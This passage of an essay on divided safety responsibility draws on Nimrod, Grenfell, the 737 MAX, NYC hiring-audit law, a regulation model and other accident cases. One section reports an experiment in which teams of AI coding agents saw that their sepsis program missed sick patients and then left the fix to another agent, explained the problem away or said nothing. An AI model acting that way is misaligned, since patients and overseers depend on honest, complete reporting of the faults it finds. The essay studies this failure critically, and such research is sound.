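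Suppose she skims because she knows about the filter, and catches only half. Then 10 harmful answers get through, which is still fewer than the 20 that would without her. The extra layer does harm only if someone else relaxes too. If the technical team stopped testing the assistant because a pharmacist now reads everything, and harmful answers rose to 250 a month, the filter would pass 50 and the pharmacist would pass 25 of those, more than the 20 that would have reached customers without her. So evidence that one layer relaxed is not enough to show that dividing the work made things worse.

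Layers can also fail together even when everyone stays careful. The filter and the pharmacist might both miss the same unusual abbreviation for a dose. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes how components can produce a bad result together, using the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed, a database adds his recent messages about deadlines and working late at night, and an outside service classifies the result as a crisis. His moment of stress leads to a formal report, even though each component may have worked as its maker intended.

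People can feel less responsible for acting when they believe others could act too, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom as another student seemed to have a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The students were strangers with no assigned duties, whereas auditors and regulators have contracts and legal powers, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

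The problem of many hands, which is about whom to blame after a failure, is easily confused with diffusion of responsibility, which is about how people act beforehand. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) list diffused responsibility among four familiar barriers to holding anyone accountable for AI. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they argue that in some arrangements no amount of effort will produce accountability until the arrangement itself changes. They classify ways to escape accountability but don't measure whether those arrangements fail more often.

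### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked during or after refuelling in the air and ignited on a hot-air duct. The aircraft's safety case, the kind of document that OpenAI and Google DeepMind now use for AI, was meant to find dangers like this one. In *The Nimrod Review*, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated why the safety case had missed it.

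Three organisations worked on the safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, analysed the hazards. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work and accepted it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave criticised all three, and much of his criticism concerns what each took from the others:

- BAE Systems left many hazards for someone else to resolve, often with a recommendation for further work. It had marked 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the passage in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard from the duct was both.
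- The project team believed that BAE Systems had finished the analysis properly, and it took comfort from QinetiQ's support. It did not read the reports carefully. It later classed the duct hazard as tolerable.
- QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports. It had never clarified what its role as independent adviser required.

All three also assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for over 30 years.

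This is fairly good evidence that trust replaced checking, because anyone who looked at the reports could have seen how many hazards were still open. But Haddon-Cave also found that BAE Systems gave the other two the misleading impression, at handover meetings in 2004, that the task was complete. A careful project team might have caught this, but the Review doesn't establish whether the team would have been more careful without QinetiQ.

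Haddon-Cave also listed faults common to safety cases in general. One, reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, is that audits tend to examine how a company produced the safety case rather than the safety case itself. The White House accord has the same weakness, since it calls for auditors to check whether controls are operating as intended.

### The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower

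Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London. During a refurbishment completed in 2016, contractors covered it with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the panels and up the building, and 72 people died.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) concerns a much longer chain than the Nimrod's. Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024) gives the chairman's list of those who failed the residents, which runs from the government and the landlord to the product certifiers, the architect, the fire engineer and the local council's building control department. On the choice of cladding, the inquiry found that almost every party was relying on another:

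| Party | What it did | Whom it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Arconic, which made the panels | Sold them while concealing how badly one version performed in fire tests | Designers, to decide whether the panels suited a building |
| British Board of Agrément, which certified them | Issued a certificate that misled readers about fire performance | Arconic, for the test data |
| Studio E, the architect | Specified the panels without understanding the danger | The fire engineer and the cladding contractor |
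| Exova, the fire engineer | Wrote in a draft that the work would not worsen external fire spread, subject to later confirmation | Others, to come back to it with the details; it never completed the strategy |
| Rydon, the principal contractor | Managed the project without clear responsibilities for fire safety | Its subcontractors and consultants |
| Harley, the cladding contractor | Designed and installed the cladding | The other firms and, in the end, building control |
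| The council's building control | Approved the work without properly scrutinising the materials | The design team's competence |

Exova's draft described its statement about external fire spread as provisional, but nobody was responsible for checking that a final one followed. An AI developer's model documentation can fail in the same way if it advises customers to test the model for their own use and no one checks whether they did.

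*Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*, a summary by the law firm CMS, quotes the inquiry's finding that the contractor assumed "someone else was responsible for matters affecting fire safety". The inquiry made much the same finding about the architect and the cladding contractor. Accident reports rarely describe diffusion of responsibility more directly.

A single checker might not have stopped the cladding either. The inquiry also found widespread incompetence, and a sole decision-maker who didn't understand the fire regulations would have approved the panels too. Having seven parties should have made it more likely that at least one understood the regulations, but almost all of them assumed that someone competent had looked at the panels, so the extra parties added little protection.

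### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the flight-control software MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft in the United States, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Selected Boeing employees check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet the rules, while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA delegates this work because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than the government's do, and AI developers are attractive judges of their own systems for the same reason.

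Several parties treated MCAS, the automated flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, as safe because they trusted someone else to act or judge correctly. Boeing counted the pilots as a safeguard, assuming they would recognise a malfunction and correct it within about four seconds. The pilots could hardly prepare for this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. FAA specialists relied on Boeing's safety analysis, and foreign regulators mostly relied on the FAA's certificate.

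The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had some knowledge of Boeing's MCAS software. But the information had reached separate groups in fragments, which made the software's significance hard to see. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. The US transportation department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of this change, while key certification engineers said they did not.

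The House of Representatives' transportation committee, in its final report of September 2020, described a 2012 Boeing simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

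The FAA's trust affected the outcome here because the agency had delegated the checking to people who knew the crucial fact and did not pass it on. OpenAI's staged reviews and Anthropic's Risk Reports also depend on employees passing unwelcome results to the people who decide, although no public agency has formally delegated its powers to those employees.

### Why the inquiries can't settle the matter

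The three inquiries are detailed, and their investigators could read private documents and question witnesses. Their accounts of what happened between the parties are very similar, but the inquiries are much weaker evidence that dividing the judgment caused the disasters.

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so nobody has looked as hard at comparable projects that went well. Suppose that in nine out of ten failed projects each party assumed another had checked. That would matter only if the assumption were less common in successful projects. No one has measured either rate, but aviation gives some reason to suspect that the assumption is common in successful projects too. US airlines went from early 2009 until January 2025 without a major fatal crash, flying mostly aircraft that the FAA had certified with the help of manufacturers' employees.

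The disasters also had other causes, which are hard to separate from missing ownership:

- **Cost.** The Nimrod Review has a chapter on this, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, which describes a 3% cut in the Ministry of Defence's budget between 2000 and 2003, along with an assumed 3% annual efficiency saving to 2004. At Grenfell the plastic-cored panels replaced more expensive zinc. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus.
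- **Dishonesty.** Boeing withheld information about MCAS, and BAE Systems hid the state of its work. The Grenfell inquiry's chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, put most of the failures there down to incompetence but some to dishonesty and greed.

A single named official at the Ministry of Defence, with the same budget and the same misleading briefing from BAE Systems, might also have signed. But divided responsibility may be part of how cost pressure causes failures, because it is easier to save money on a check if you think someone else is doing it. In that case, it makes little sense to ask whether cost pressure or divided responsibility was the real cause.

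Judging by their remedies, the people who led the inquiries thought ownership mattered. In December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new structure of "Duty Holders", people with personal responsibility for the safety of aircraft. The Grenfell inquiry recommended that a senior manager at the principal contractor give a personal undertaking when applying to build or alter a higher-risk building. These opinions are informed by years spent on the evidence, but the inquiries had not tested the remedies.

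### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 divides responsibility for an AI system among several parties. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

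The law divides responsibility awkwardly. It binds employers but not the vendors from whom most of them lease their tools. Each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The answer depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output, so two employers using identical software can reach different conclusions. An auditor then calculates how often the tool selects members of each group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints, and applicants are supposed to protect themselves by reading the audits.

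None of these parties has to decide whether a tool's bias is acceptable. The law requires an audit but doesn't limit how much bias the tool may have.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer, roughly as a keen applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

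| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The researchers found no report for 95% of employers, but they explain that outsiders can't tell how many of these employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might have published the report somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this uncertainty *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

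The results in the published audits were also suspiciously good. An impact ratio is a tool's selection rate for one group divided by its highest rate for any group, and US regulators conventionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A company's lawyers might prefer a fine for not publishing to the discrimination lawsuit that a bad result could invite.

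The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, later examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results, published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

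The comparison over the 32 companies is the most useful evidence here because two sets of officials looked at the same material. If all 17 potential problems were real, the city's review missed at least 16 of them, so that layer of oversight contributed very little.

The reason is less clear. Officials may have relaxed because an independent auditor had already checked the tools, as the theory of diffusion predicts. They may equally have lacked training or time. Nobody measured discrimination before and after the law, and *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased it. The audits that do exist cover only a narrow question. Gerchick et al. (2025), who collected 44 audit reports, note that some of the auditors themselves have argued that these are not full evaluations of the tools.

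### When regulating one firm makes the product less safe

New York regulates the companies that use hiring software but not the companies that make it. Economic theory gives a reason to worry about such an arrangement, even if every firm is honest and competent. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), since published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, presents a mathematical model of two firms that produce an AI product in sequence.

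In the simplest version, a developer raises the product's safety from zero to a level *β₀*, and a downstream firm then raises it to a final level *β₁*. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *rβ₁*. The developer gets a share *δ* of it and the downstream firm gets the rest. Each firm's costs rise with the square of what it contributes:

- Developer's profit: *δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²*
- Downstream firm's profit: *(1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²*

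A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, for the finished product or for both. Either the developer or the firm that makes the finished product can pull out if it would lose money.

Suppose *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, and the product's safety is 0.50. If the regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds, the developer can contribute nothing. The downstream firm will make up the whole 0.49, since it still earns a tiny profit by doing so and would earn none by withdrawing. The developer loses a little revenue but saves all its costs, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

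The fall can be larger. Working through the same equations for other minimum levels gives these results:

| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
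| Downstream minimum of 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer minimum of 0.50 and final minimum of 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. Below 0.375 the developer carries on as before, because the lost revenue would outweigh its savings. Above 0.50 the rule makes the product safer, although the developer contributes less than it did without regulation until the minimum reaches about 0.93. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, there is always some weak downstream rule that makes the product less safe, as long as both firms get a share of the revenue.

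In the last row, where both firms have duties, the product is twice as safe and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't have reached this result by agreement alone. Once the developer had contributed 0.50, the downstream firm would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to the promised 1.00. Knowing this, the developer would contribute less, whereas regulation lets each firm rely on the other. The researchers also solved 49,686 versions of a richer game in which the firms choose performance as well as safety, and again found that weak rules aimed mainly at the downstream firm could backfire.

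The model gives the second side of the argument a precise mechanism that doesn't require anyone to be lazy or confused. The developer reduces its effort because it correctly predicts that the other firm will compensate. But the same model supports the first side when the duties are well placed, so it is an argument only against dividing responsibility badly.

It is unclear how far the model applies to real companies. It treats safety as a single quantity that everyone can see, but the pharmacy chain can't see how thoroughly the developer tested its AI model. It also assumes that firms obey the rule and that customers pay for extra safety. New York's law fits the model only loosely, because it targets the downstream firm but sets no minimum. Laufer states in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East, that the model does not measure any existing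 law.

### Teams of AI agents that check less

Only one of the AI studies described here is a randomised experiment, and it tests AI agents, not institutions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Agents have no salary or career to protect, so the results can't show directly how auditors or regulators behave. But the researchers could control who was responsible for what, which no accident inquiry can do.

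In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They received 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 had sepsis. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of the cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, because treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. Treating 27 patients, the fewest that would reach 95%, and discharging the other 73 already averages $1,445. The agents therefore had to make a safety judgment about how many missed cases to accept in return for lower costs.

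In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In another, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message one another. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. They then tried changes to the team, such as adding reviewers, opening a group chat, and giving one coder responsibility for the finished system's safety and the power to change anyone's work. They also had the manager write a document listing the system's safety requirements.

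The table shows how many percentage points more of the sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team did:

| Model | Single agent | Team with a safety lead | Team with a safety lead and safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 23 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 38 | 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 16 | 19 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | −1 | 11 |

With the three more capable models, dividing the work made the program far worse at finding sick patients. Adding reviews by separate agents, the other coders or the manager did not reliably fix this, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the whole system's safety usually fixed it, but telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably work.

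To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing sick patients and tried to fix the problem. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that saw the problem said it was another agent's to fix, some explained it away, and some said nothing. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and trying to fix the problem, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. They attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility.

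The evidence for that last step is weaker than for the rest. The researchers assigned the set-ups at random, so the arrangement of the team did cause the difference in results. But they only observed the testing and fixing, as they acknowledge, and something else might have caused both those behaviours and the scores. For example, a coder with one-eighth of the task and no way to message its colleagues may not know that the whole program is failing. A group chat did close some of the gap for two of the models.

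The second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, weakens the result further. Teams again did worse than single agents, by 12 to 17 points for four models and by 3 points for Mythos Preview. But the safety lead alone made almost no difference on average, and the three behaviours explained little of the gap. The lead and the document together closed about two-thirds of the gap. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of teams of Opus 4.1 agents above that of the single agent.

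A higher safety score doesn't necessarily mean a better program. The two goals conflict, so a program that catches more sepsis nearly always costs more, and one that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score. Mythos Preview's team with a safety lead caught 20 points more than the single agent did, which may be excellent judgment or excessive, expensive caution. The experiment shows that naming a safety lead moves a team towards safety, but not that the lead found the right balance, because the researchers had to choose a standard for that and chose the single agent's behaviour.

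Even so, this is the clearest evidence that adding checkers differs from assigning responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues named one of the coders as lead without changing the model or the size of the team. The resulting improvement on the sepsis task therefore can't be due to a bigger budget or more honest colleagues, explanations that the inquiries leave open. Trying the same comparison on people would be a natural next step.

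### A comparison that would settle it

In a direct test, researchers would take organisations that already use several layers of review, such as a large group of hospitals assessing AI tools, and randomly assign them to different ways of dividing the judgment. All would have the same evidence, number of staff and budget. The researchers would plant known faults in the files, including some that a supplier appears to have concealed, and count how many get through the whole process. This would avoid the main weakness of inquiries, because the researchers would learn about the reviews that worked as well as those that failed.

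A test would need to vary separately whether one reviewer or several examine a file, with total hours held constant, and whether there is an owner who must make the final judgment and give reasons. If several reviewers without an owner missed the most faults, and naming an owner removed the difference, the second side would be right that ownership was missing and the first side would be right to keep the layers of review. If naming an owner made no difference, the inquiries' remedies would look doubtful.

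The study could be a manageable size. By a standard calculation, it would need roughly 290 planted faults in each group to distinguish a process that catches 80% of faults from one that catches 70%, and more if reviewers in the same hospital tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers would also have to count false alarms, because otherwise an owner who rejected everything would score best. The hardest part would be imitating the pressure of a real deadline, with a customer waiting and money at stake.

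Part of such a study already exists in New York. City officials and the comptroller's staff read the same 32 audits and reached very different results, but the comptroller's staff knew they were checking someone else's work and had reason to look for mistakes. A third group could read the same audits after being told that nobody else would, and a fourth after being told that an expert had already approved them.

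## Whether naming one owner improves decisions

Several regimes already name an owner and give that owner something to sign. The owners' powers differ greatly between regimes, so comparing them gives some idea of what naming an owner achieves by itself, although nobody designed the regimes as experiments.

| | Qualified Person (EU medicines) | Clinical safety officer (NHS in England) | Authorised self-driving entity (UK vehicles) | Senior manager (UK finance) |
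|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is | A scientist named on the manufacturer's authorisation | A clinician trained in digital safety | A company, usually the vehicle's maker or software developer | An executive whom regulators have approved |
| What they put their name to | A certificate for each batch | The safety case for a product or for its local use | The case for authorising the vehicle | A statement of the areas they are responsible for |
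| What evidence they can demand | Test results, audit reports and a record of the supply chain | The hazard log and the supplier's safety case | Its own data on how the vehicle drives | Whatever their position in the firm lets them obtain |
| Whether they can stop release | Yes | In theory, but many tools go into use without a safety case | Yes, and so can the government | Only if their job includes that power |
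| What happens if they are wrong | Suspension, discipline or loss of the role | Possible professional discipline | Fines, loss of authorisation, or prosecution for false safety information | A fine or a ban if they failed to take reasonable steps |

### The Qualified Person's signature

European law has required a Qualified Person (QP) since 1975. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), a company can't get an authorisation to make medicines without at least one QP, who normally needs a four-year degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and two years of practical experience. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) sets out how a batch gets released:

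1. At each EU site that does part of the work, a QP signs a statement that the site followed good manufacturing practice and its written agreement.
2. The QP responsible for the finished batch makes sure of 21 points. For example, the QP must have a record of the whole supply chain and the audit reports on the sites involved, and someone must have assessed the effect of any change in manufacturing.
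3. Trained staff or outside firms can carry out these checks for the QP, but only a QP can certify the batch.
4. The QP signs a certificate and records it in a register, which inspectors can examine for at least five years.
5. Until then, the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine, and separate storage, labels or software keep it out of saleable stock.

The quarantine gives the signature its force, because the medicine stays off the market if the QP does nothing.

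The directive also requires the company to enable the QP to do the job, and the Royal Society of Biology's *Code of Practice for Qualified Persons* (2009), which covers QPs in the UK, calls for QPs to have access at all times to the files regulators used to approve the medicine. A QP under undue pressure from their employer can get confidential advice from a professional body. Professional bodies can also discipline a QP who certifies a batch without making sure the checks were done, and the regulator can remove the QP's name from the company's authorisation.

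But the QP makes only a small part of the safety judgment. Regulators have already weighed the medicine's benefits against its risks, and the QP certifies that the batch matches what they approved. The QP comes closer to judging safety when something unexpected happens in production. If the ingredients and the finished medicine still meet their specifications, the QP may certify the batch after a risk assessment has concluded that the effect on quality, safety and effectiveness is negligible.

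GMP News' *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* describes a harder case, in which inspectors have found that a factory breaks the rules but rejecting its medicine would cause a shortage. Patients could suffer either way, so this is a safety judgment. Of nearly 1,800 QPs, 413 replied. Among them, 44% would be prepared to certify a batch to avoid the shortage, and 60% would do so if the medicine was critical. Most did not want to make the judgment alone, and more than 90% thought they would need to contact the authorities first.

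The survey covers what QPs say they would do, not whether they make medicines safer. That would be difficult to find out, because every batch in the EU needs a QP and there are no batches without one to compare. Researchers could compare the EU with countries that have no QPs, but those countries' medicines rules differ in many other ways.

### Clinical safety officers without a gate

The English health service has a similar role, but with a much weaker approval step. Since 2009, two standards have covered health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the software, such as a hospital trust. Both organisations must carry out a risk assessment under a clinical safety officer and produce a safety case. Different customers can reuse the manufacturer's safety case, but each hospital must write its own for how it will use the product.

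The officer's authority is less clear than a QP's. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists tasks such as reviewing the safety case report and evaluating the evidence that risks "have been mitigated or accepted". An officer could do both well while someone else decided which risks to accept.

Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, measured how often the safety cases exist. In early 2025 they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 178 supplied at least some data. These organisations reported 14,747 digital tools in use, counting a product once for each organisation that had deployed it. Of the tools with information about safety cases, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. At the median organisation, about a quarter of tools had both. Sixteen organisations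 had no recorded assessment for any of their tools.

These figures are counts of documents and don't measure injuries. Some of the tools may pose little danger, since the standards also cover clerical software, and a few organisations may have misplaced their files. The study suggests that most tools reach staff and patients without the judgment that a clinical safety officer was supposed to support, but it doesn't show that these officers judge badly. Nobody monitors compliance centrally, so a hospital that skips the step may never be contacted about it.

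The standards also have less legal force than their wording suggests. Organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This is a weaker duty than complying with them, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe the standards as legal requirements. Parliament has since created powers to make compliance compulsory, for software suppliers as well as health organisations, and future versions will probably be issued under those powers. The 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 consistently found the existing means of enforcement insufficient, and all of them identified critical gaps in the standards, including the governance of AI. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards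 DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

The two regimes may plausibly differ because a medicine can't leave quarantine without a signature, whereas a hospital can switch on software without one. This is unproven, because drug makers also face regular inspections, and a factory's batches resemble one another much more than a hospital's software does. A shortage of people with the title can't explain the difference, since thousands of clinical safety officers have completed the training. The NHS also requires approval before release in at least one place. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes a scheme in which suppliers submit their safety documents for a full assessment, and a central group then issues a "Clinical Authority to Release". Comparing tools inside and outside that scheme would be a fairly easy way to test whether the approval requirement matters.

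### A company as owner

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for keeping a self-driving vehicle safe. Before a vehicle can legally drive itself, the transport secretary must be satisfied that it can do so safely and within the law. The government must set safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company that ensures the vehicle still drives safely and legally after its software changes or it encounters new conditions.

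A public authority therefore makes the first judgment, and the company must make sure it remains true. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation and fine the company. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime, with a heavier maximum sentence if someone dies or is seriously injured.

Naming a company gives injured people a defendant with money, but it doesn't settle who inside the company is responsible when many people contributed to a decision (the problem of many hands). The Act partly deals with this by providing for the company to nominate an individual who is responsible for whether the information it gives the government is complete and true. That person isn't responsible for whether the vehicle is safe enough. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there are no results to evaluate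 yet.

### Senior managers in finance

UK regulators began applying the Senior Managers and Certification Regime to banks in 2016. A parliamentary commission had found that top bankers avoided accountability for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the regime, regulators approve the people in the most senior jobs, and a written statement sets out what each is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, provided it can show the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

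The case of Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, is an unusually close parallel to the AI supply chain. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system that a sister company had built and would run. The system failed, locking many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed the supplier properly, and had relied too readily on the supplier's assurance that it was ready.

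The pharmacy chain's chief pharmacist would be in a similar position if she accepted a developer's word that its model handled doses reliably. Under a duty like Abarca's, she would have to ask what the developer's claim was based on, but would not have to test the model herself.

A 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority gives some evidence, though weak, that the regime improved people's behaviour. The great majority of the firms it surveyed thought so, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work, and the survey could not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. It also measured opinions about conduct rather than the number of bad decisions.

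The regime also does not require anyone to decide whether a particular AI system is acceptable. A bank could make one manager responsible for all its technology, and that manager might never look at the new chatbot. Naming the manager would then help mainly after the chatbot had done harm, by giving the regulator someone to question.

### The moral crumple zone

The most serious objection to naming an owner is that the named person may take the blame for things they could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an accident absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

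One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who were formally in charge and had failed to notice that a valve was stuck open. But a light in the control room had misled them, because it showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, not that the valve had closed.

A clinician who uses AI could end up in the same position. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, discusses a tool that predicts whether a patient with diabetes will develop a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. The records used to train it have more gaps for patients from deprived areas, so its predictions may be worse for them. The clinician sees only "high" or "low" risk and can't tell that other clinics' record-keeping,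 perhaps years earlier, has distorted the prediction. If a patient goes without treatment as a result, people will ask the clinician why. Safety researchers call someone in this position a *liability sink*, a term close in meaning to Elish's.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

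The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to wait another second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and, a few months earlier, had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one.

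The NTSB's findings and the legal outcomes look very different side by side:

| Party | What the NTSB found | What happened in law |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | She was looking at her phone instead of the road, which was the probable cause of the crash | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020; she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation |
| Uber | It assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and did too little about their growing trust in the car, all because of an inadequate safety culture | Prosecutors said in 2019 that it was not criminally liable; it settled with Herzberg's family |
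| State and federal regulators | They exercised too little control over the testing of such cars | No charges |
| Herzberg | She crossed away from a crosswalk, possibly with her judgment impaired by drugs | She died in the crash |

The case only partly fits Elish's description, because Vasquez was not blameless. She had working brakes and a clear duty to watch, and the NTSB thought she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been paying attention. But Uber's decisions had made her the last safeguard, and an unreliable one. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it closely, and Uber underestimated this. Vasquez is the only person a criminal court held responsible.

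The NTSB looks for every cause that someone could remove, whereas a prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime. That is usually easier against one distracted driver than against a company over its safety culture, so the different outcomes don't prove that prosecutors acted unfairly. A civil trial might have examined Uber's part in more detail. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity, and point out that a company may settle partly to keep a court from looking closely at how it works.

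The crash is weaker evidence against naming an owner than it first appears. Vasquez was an operator, and nobody had asked her to judge whether the car was safe enough for public roads with one person in it. Someone at Uber must in effect have accepted that risk, but the accident report names no individual. Ryan and colleagues treat this as a problem of many hands. With no named owner above her, the blame fell on Vasquez, the person closest to the crash. An owner at Uber would at least have had to explain the decision to remove the second staff member.

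### Authority must come with the name

Naming an owner who lacks power would only shift the blame to someone higher up the organisation who also had little control over the outcome. The usual reply is that the owner must also be given authority and information. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) argue in *What's my role?* that setting out everyone's safety roles and potential liability early in a system's life can keep the nearest operator from carrying all the blame. It can also protect an engineer or manager who did the job carefully and can show it.

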